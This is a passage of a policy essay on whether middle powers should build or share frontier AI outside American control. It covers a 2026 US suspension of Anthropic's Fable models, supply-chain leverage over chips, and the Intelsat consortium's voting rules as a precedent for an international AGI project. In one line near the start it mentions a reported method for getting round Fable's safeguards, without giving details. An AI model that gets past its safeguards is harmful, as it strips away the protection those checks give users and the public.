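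Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the government did not publish its evidence.

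About two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter mentioned promises from Anthropic, including one to look for and address security risks.

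Leicht thinks the officials acted for domestic reasons and hardly considered the allies. If so, good relations with Washington would not have helped much. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. American organisations were the first to get Mythos back.

The order strengthened the case for a model outside American control, but it also showed that anyone trying to build one would depend on American AI agents. Agents now write much of the code at leading laboratories, and a new project would have to rent them because it would have no good ones of its own. Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits how other developers can use its strongest models to build frontier systems. He hopes that a competitor such as OpenAI would sell access for the first year or so.

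Rented computing has the same weakness. Abecassis and colleagues would accept it at first but want members to use as few foreign-owned machines as possible, even when the machines are inside member countries. Brookings warns that Washington could tighten the conditions in cloud contracts, and US rules of November 2026 already cover chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. A consortium renting chips from Amazon or Microsoft might lose access to them as quickly as Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable.

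### Could the others hit back?

The United States also depends on foreign suppliers, and Leicht would use this dependence as a "coercion shield." If Washington stopped chip sales to the project, members would stop selling what American companies need to build AI. He aims the threat partly at Nvidia, which would lose business quickly and might then lobby for the project. The demand is modest because members would only ask to keep buying chips.

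The three strongest cards are in different hands:

| Input | Main supplier | How soon would a cut-off hurt? | Would the country take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, in the Netherlands | Slowly, because existing machines would keep running | Perhaps, as a member of the EU |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea | Probably within months | Unlikely, in Leicht's view |
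| Manufacture of the chips themselves | TSMC, in Taiwan | Almost at once | Very unlikely, since it relies on American arms |

The countries Leicht considers most likely to found the project hold only the first, which is also the slowest to work. The Netherlands is not among the 18 states that have agreed to buy computing time from the gigafactories, so its government may not be eager to risk ASML, the country's most valuable company, for a shared model. ASML sells many of its best machines to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, so an embargo on them would hurt Taiwan and South Korea before the United States. It would also reduce the supply of chips that the project wanted to buy.

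Washington could also retaliate with export restrictions of its own. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and American export rules already apply to some foreign equipment that contains American technology. If both sides carried out their threats, neither could make many advanced chips, but the United States would still have about three-quarters of the world's AI compute.

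Brookings opposes the idea. It favors reminding Washington that dependence runs both ways, but thinks a threat to withhold these supplies would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. Leicht admits that the shield is very risky, and that members could not use the same leverage for anything else, such as a guarantee of access to American models. The threat is most believable if members never have to make it openly. Because of ASML, a few officials in Washington may already hesitate to cut off Europe, though this would be hard to prove.

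### Sharing the use of AI instead of its development

Brookings recommends that middle powers spend less on general models and more on applying AI. Chinese developers give away models that are close to the frontier, which weakens the commercial case for training another. But others can't download the data from Japanese factories or German railways. Hospitals and power companies may also choose a supplier under a legal system they trust over a cheaper Chinese one.

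It suggests starting from Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and industry. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, so it also depends on American exports. But it needs far fewer chips than a frontier project and does not have to train the world's largest model before a competitor does. Its main robotics model is due around the financial year 2030.

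Leicht replies that a second-best model is useless if the United States keeps its best models for its own army and companies, because a country with a weaker system will still be at its mercy. If the United States lets other countries buy its best models, Leicht argues, they should do that instead of paying to train their own. Abecassis and colleagues add that the free models may not remain free, because governments will probably stop developers from releasing models that could help with serious attacks.

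The events of June 2026 don't fit either of Leicht's cases very well. Washington restricted two models for 18 days, and people could still use Anthropic's older ones. A hospital that relied on Fable would have benefited from a decent substitute, even one several months behind. An open model that runs on shared public machines, as Apertus already does on a small scale, could provide that for a tiny fraction of $500 billion. Such a model would help little against a permanent ban if the best models proved decisive in war or business.

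Brookings estimates that its own programme would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, about as much as Leicht's laboratory, and concedes that Europe's existing funds could cover only tens of billions. But governments can buy the programme in pieces. If they run out of money after equipping the railways and half the hospitals, they still have those systems, whereas half a frontier cluster in 2028 may not produce a model that anyone prefers to the American ones.

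An American embargo would also affect the two plans differently. Chips already running hospital software would keep running it until they wore out, and their owners could install better open models as they appeared. A frontier laboratory with the same chips would fall further behind each year, and its governments would have to justify its continued funding to voters.

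## Should the leading power be given a veto from the start?

A consortium that included the United States would have less to fear from an American chip embargo, but Washington would probably want control in return. The first rules of the satellite consortium Intelsat, from 1964, gave it that control by letting the United States block any decision. The other members accepted this partly because Washington promised to renegotiate within a few years. One recent AI proposal copies Intelsat closely, including the American majority.

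### How the United States controlled Intelsat

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One suggestion he accepted was to build a worldwide network of communications satellites, because American engineers already led in that field. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to build the network with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the government feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. The government wanted the network to reach developing countries too, to keep them from turning communist.

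European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Australia, Canada and Japan as a counterweight. It also kept the talks out of the United Nations, where developing countries would have wanted one vote each.

Under the interim agreement of August 1964, a member's votes equalled its share of the investment. The negotiators based the shares on expected international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share because of places like Hawaii. The text in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought's figure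 of 60.1% looks like a slip.)

Ordinary matters needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could outvote everyone else. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. For some of these, the margin fell to 8.5 if members had not agreed within 60 days.

| Kind of decision in 1964 | Votes needed | Could the United States block it alone? | Could the Europeans block it together? |
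|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Majority of votes cast | Yes | No |
| Fourteen listed matters | 73.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Some of those, after 60 days | 69.5 | Yes | No |

Australia, Canada and Japan together held exactly the 8.5 votes the United States needed after 60 days, so it could then win without any European support. The Europeans might soon lose even the power to delay a decision, if non-European newcomers gained about 4.4% of the votes and sided with those four countries. Newcomers could hold up to 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, but the American share could never fall below about 50.6%. Forethought notes that in practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

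The partners got satellite service much sooner than they could have built it themselves. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and had worldwide coverage by 1969. Members earned a return on their capital, and their companies could compete for contracts. They could also use inventions from the joint work without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment and not for rockets. Europe therefore still needed American launches, which gave Washington power over the Symphonie satellites a few years later.

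### How the partners reduced American control

The interim agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, with the goal of bringing them into force a year later. The Europeans and the Americans both expected the American technical lead to shrink. The Europeans therefore had reason to postpone the hardest bargaining, while Washington tried to prolong the interim period as much as possible. Talks opened in February 1969, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late.

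The interim rules remained in force until the members replaced them. The new agreement needed the approval of two-thirds of the members, together holding two-thirds of the investment shares. The United States still held more than half of the shares, so it could have kept its veto by refusing to ratify. It may have given way because it had already used its early control to get what it most wanted, a system of high-orbit satellites that could serve poor countries with fairly simple ground stations. It had also known since 1964 that the permanent terms would be less favourable.

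The permanent agreement, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), tied each member's investment share to its use of the satellites and let no governor cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. A substantive decision needed the support of at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could still block one if it held 40%. But a decision also passed if all but three governors voted for it, whatever their shares. On a board of 20, the United States would need three other governors to help it block something the rest wanted. Comsat's contract to manage the system ended after six years.

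### Competing satellites and the end of the consortium

*Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986) recounts how the Intelsat talks stalled in 1964 over whether members could build their own satellites. The Europeans wanted that freedom when their national interest required it, while the United States wanted a single global system. The negotiators wrote the American aim into the preamble and left the rest to verbal assurances. The permanent agreement allowed competing international systems, but a member had to consult Intelsat first to avoid "significant economic harm" to the joint one. Intelsat's assembly, where every country had one vote, could then only issue a recommendation.

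The United States later turned against the single system. Five companies asked to run their own international satellites, and in November 1984 President Reagan decided that the national interest required such systems. American regulators gave conditional approval the following July. The government kept the new systems out of the public telephone network, which protected most of Intelsat's business for a time.

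A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, was founded in 1971 but stayed small. Regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat competed with Intelsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took its telephone traffic in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge every country the same rates, so when competition forced prices down on busy routes, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War gave Washington less reason to court those countries.

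The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, 37 years after they founded it. A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, still looks after the orbital positions and radio frequencies the members acquired together. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2018) describes a treaty amendment meant to protect these positions and frequencies even if a company other than Intelsat uses them.

### What the AI proposals would share

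The most ambitious AI proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It would have given one international laboratory the sole right to develop advanced AI. The laboratory would work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically valuable work people do. Governments that signed would make cloud companies stop any other training run above 10^24 operations. Switzerland's Apertus, a modest public model, later needed about six times that. The laboratory would keep its computers off the internet, perhaps in Singapore, and share the benefits among all signatories. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately left aside whether governments would accept the moratorium, which would have required both the United States and China to halt their companies' most advanced work.

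Each CERN member state has one vote on the council, and the United States is not a member, although many American physicists work there. A "CERN for AI" with the same voting rule would give the United States no more votes than Portugal, even if most of the laboratory's chips were American. Forethought thinks CERN is a poor model for AGI development because people would use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, whereas CERN does basic science.

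Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would start with a pilot project, expand depending on the results, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. It would seek agreements with adversaries only after that. Training would take place at sites with strict security. Members would get access to advanced chips. This gives allies a strong reason to join but the United States a weak one, since it already controls the chips. Belfield hopes that a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a national one.

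Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies that would cooperate on safety research, critical minerals, incident reporting and faster approval of each other's data centres. They do not propose a shared AI model, so members would have much less to disagree about when they vote. The United States would join to gain access to sites and electricity. In their financial model of ten countries, the country ranks second as a place to build a data centre, but drops to fifth if American projects take a year longer.

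The closest copy of the satellite consortium is "Intelsat for AGI", from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later, even though Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

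The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the project's rules, whether or not they joined, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders. The United States could block these too, but could not pass them without at least five other founders.

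If all nine founders agreed, they would have 67% of the votes, barely more than the required two-thirds. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% available to them and the project counted only votes that governments could cast, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and its only constraint would be needing the support of five other founders.

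The project would own the models and hire one or more companies to build them. It would encrypt each model and give every founder a part, and any six founders together could unlock it. Taken literally, this would let six allies unlock a model without the United States, even though the voting rules would let the United States veto its release. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* worried that a multinational project could hardly stop its technology from spreading.

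Forethought thinks Washington might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips and chipmaking machines. The other founders could also threaten to withhold those supplies, but that would carry the same risks as Leicht's "coercion shield".

### The case for a guaranteed veto

A leading power that can succeed alone has little reason to let others overrule it. Comsat, the American satellite company, raised $200 million from investors, as much as Intelsat's interim agreement estimated the whole system would cost. It had also ordered the first satellite before the other governments signed. The United States wanted partners mainly because a shared system would impress developing countries more than an American one.

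Money is an even weaker attraction in AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion for 2026, which is more than Leicht's estimate of what a rival project would cost over four years.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that working alone is worth 10 to the leader. Joining is worth 14 if the leader gets its way on the main decisions and 4 if the others outvote it, for example by publishing a model it wanted to keep secret. If *q* is its chance of being outvoted, joining is worth 14 − 10*q* on average, so the leader will join only if *q* is below 0.4. With a veto, it could block the decisions it would otherwise lose, and the resulting deadlock might be worth 9. Joining would then be worth 14 − 5*q* on average, and the leader would join as long as *q* was below 0.8.

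An excluded leader could also defeat the purpose of a cautious project. If the members agreed to test each model for six months before building a stronger one, American companies could carry on without waiting, and the agreement would then slow down only the members.

Refusing the leading power a formal veto might not reduce its power much, because a state that supplied most of the chips could threaten to leave whenever it was about to lose a vote. But written rules can at least reserve some decisions for the other members. Intelsat's rules gave the Europeans a right to delay decisions on listed matters, which they would not have had if Comsat had only sold them satellite service.

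### The case against it

Members would pay for a project they could not direct, as allies would have with the Multilateral Force. Founders in Forethought's plan would invest in proportion to their equity, so a $500 billion project would require $75 billion from the eight junior founders. They could jointly stop a release they considered dangerous, but could not approve one that Washington opposed, even if they needed the model for their own hospitals or defence.

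A veto also outlasts the government that negotiated it. The United States defended a single satellite system for about two decades before Reagan changed the policy. American AI policy has changed much faster, and the United States dropped out of the testing network's joint tests within months of a change of president. Allies who trusted one administration with a veto might find the next one using it to get trade concessions.

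Such a change would especially harm members under Forethought's plan, because they would promise not to train models above 10^27 operations without the project's permission. If leading runs have followed their earlier trend, they passed that level in 2026. Members would thus give up the right to build their own frontier model, which some middle powers might otherwise try to do without the United States. By contrast, Europeans who disliked Intelsat's decisions still had their undersea cables as an alternative.

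The arguments for a veto are strongest at the start, when the leader can most easily walk away, while the arguments against it grow stronger as members put in more money and close their own projects. This favours a veto that narrows or weakens over time, provided the leader cannot easily prevent the change.

### Could members limit the veto?

A veto could apply only to security matters, such as who may hold a copy of the model. Limited vetoes work elsewhere. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China can block changes to the bank's basic design but not ordinary loans. A veto limited to security has less precedent in jointly owned technology. The United States would have had a similar veto over firing the Multilateral Force's missiles, but the fleet was never built.

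Almost any decision about a powerful model might affect security, so someone would have to rule on what the veto covered. Intelsat faced a similar problem because its governors decided procedural questions differently, by simple majority with one vote each. The chairman ruled on whether a question was procedural, and two-thirds of the governors present and voting could overrule him. An AI project could use the same method to decide whether a question concerned security. The United States would probably object that its allies could then decide what counted as a threat to it.

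Votes that change with contributions have the best precedent. Intelsat's permanent agreement tied each member's investment to its use of the system and capped the largest user's vote at 40%. In an AI project, the balance of votes would depend heavily on which contributions counted. If votes were based on the chips each member supplied, the United States might start with about three-quarters of the votes and keep that share for years. Basing votes on use would let the other members gain influence as their companies and public services used the models more, though they would also have to pay more. A cap would still be necessary, because American companies might be the heaviest users too.

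An expiry clause would end the leading power's veto on a fixed day unless the other members voted to extend it. Intelsat is only a partial precedent, because its founders set a date only for new talks, and the old rules continued until the United States accepted replacements. The leading power could still threaten to leave as the expiry date approached, so the other members would need to have something it wanted by then.

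Forethought proposes that members agree on permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The partners in Intelsat could wait because they expected to catch up. In AI the leader may pull further ahead, particularly if its models speed up its research, and after AGI it might not need its partners' scientists or money. The other members would do better to settle terms earlier, while the leader still needs their chipmaking machines and electricity.

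Members could also insist on keeping part of the compute on their own soil. Forethought would put half of it outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Intelsat is again a partial precedent, because members could own and operate the ground stations in their territory. A country could not use the satellites without a station, so the United States needed that country's cooperation. But a member that broke with the consortium could not use the satellites either, since it did not control them.

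Data centres abroad would give members more than ground stations did, provided members also had a usable copy of the model. They could then keep running it if the United States left, though they would probably still need American chips to train the next one. Shutdown switches are untested in a project of this kind. If each of the nine founders could use them alone, each would have a veto over the project's daily work, and a government angry about something unrelated could stop everyone's research.

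Spreading the chips would also slow construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. If the project started training when the American half was ready, the United States would hold all the working chips until the other sites opened, whatever the treaty said about the final division. The other members could prevent this by making the American half wait for theirs, but the United States might not accept a delay of a year and a half while its own companies kept building.
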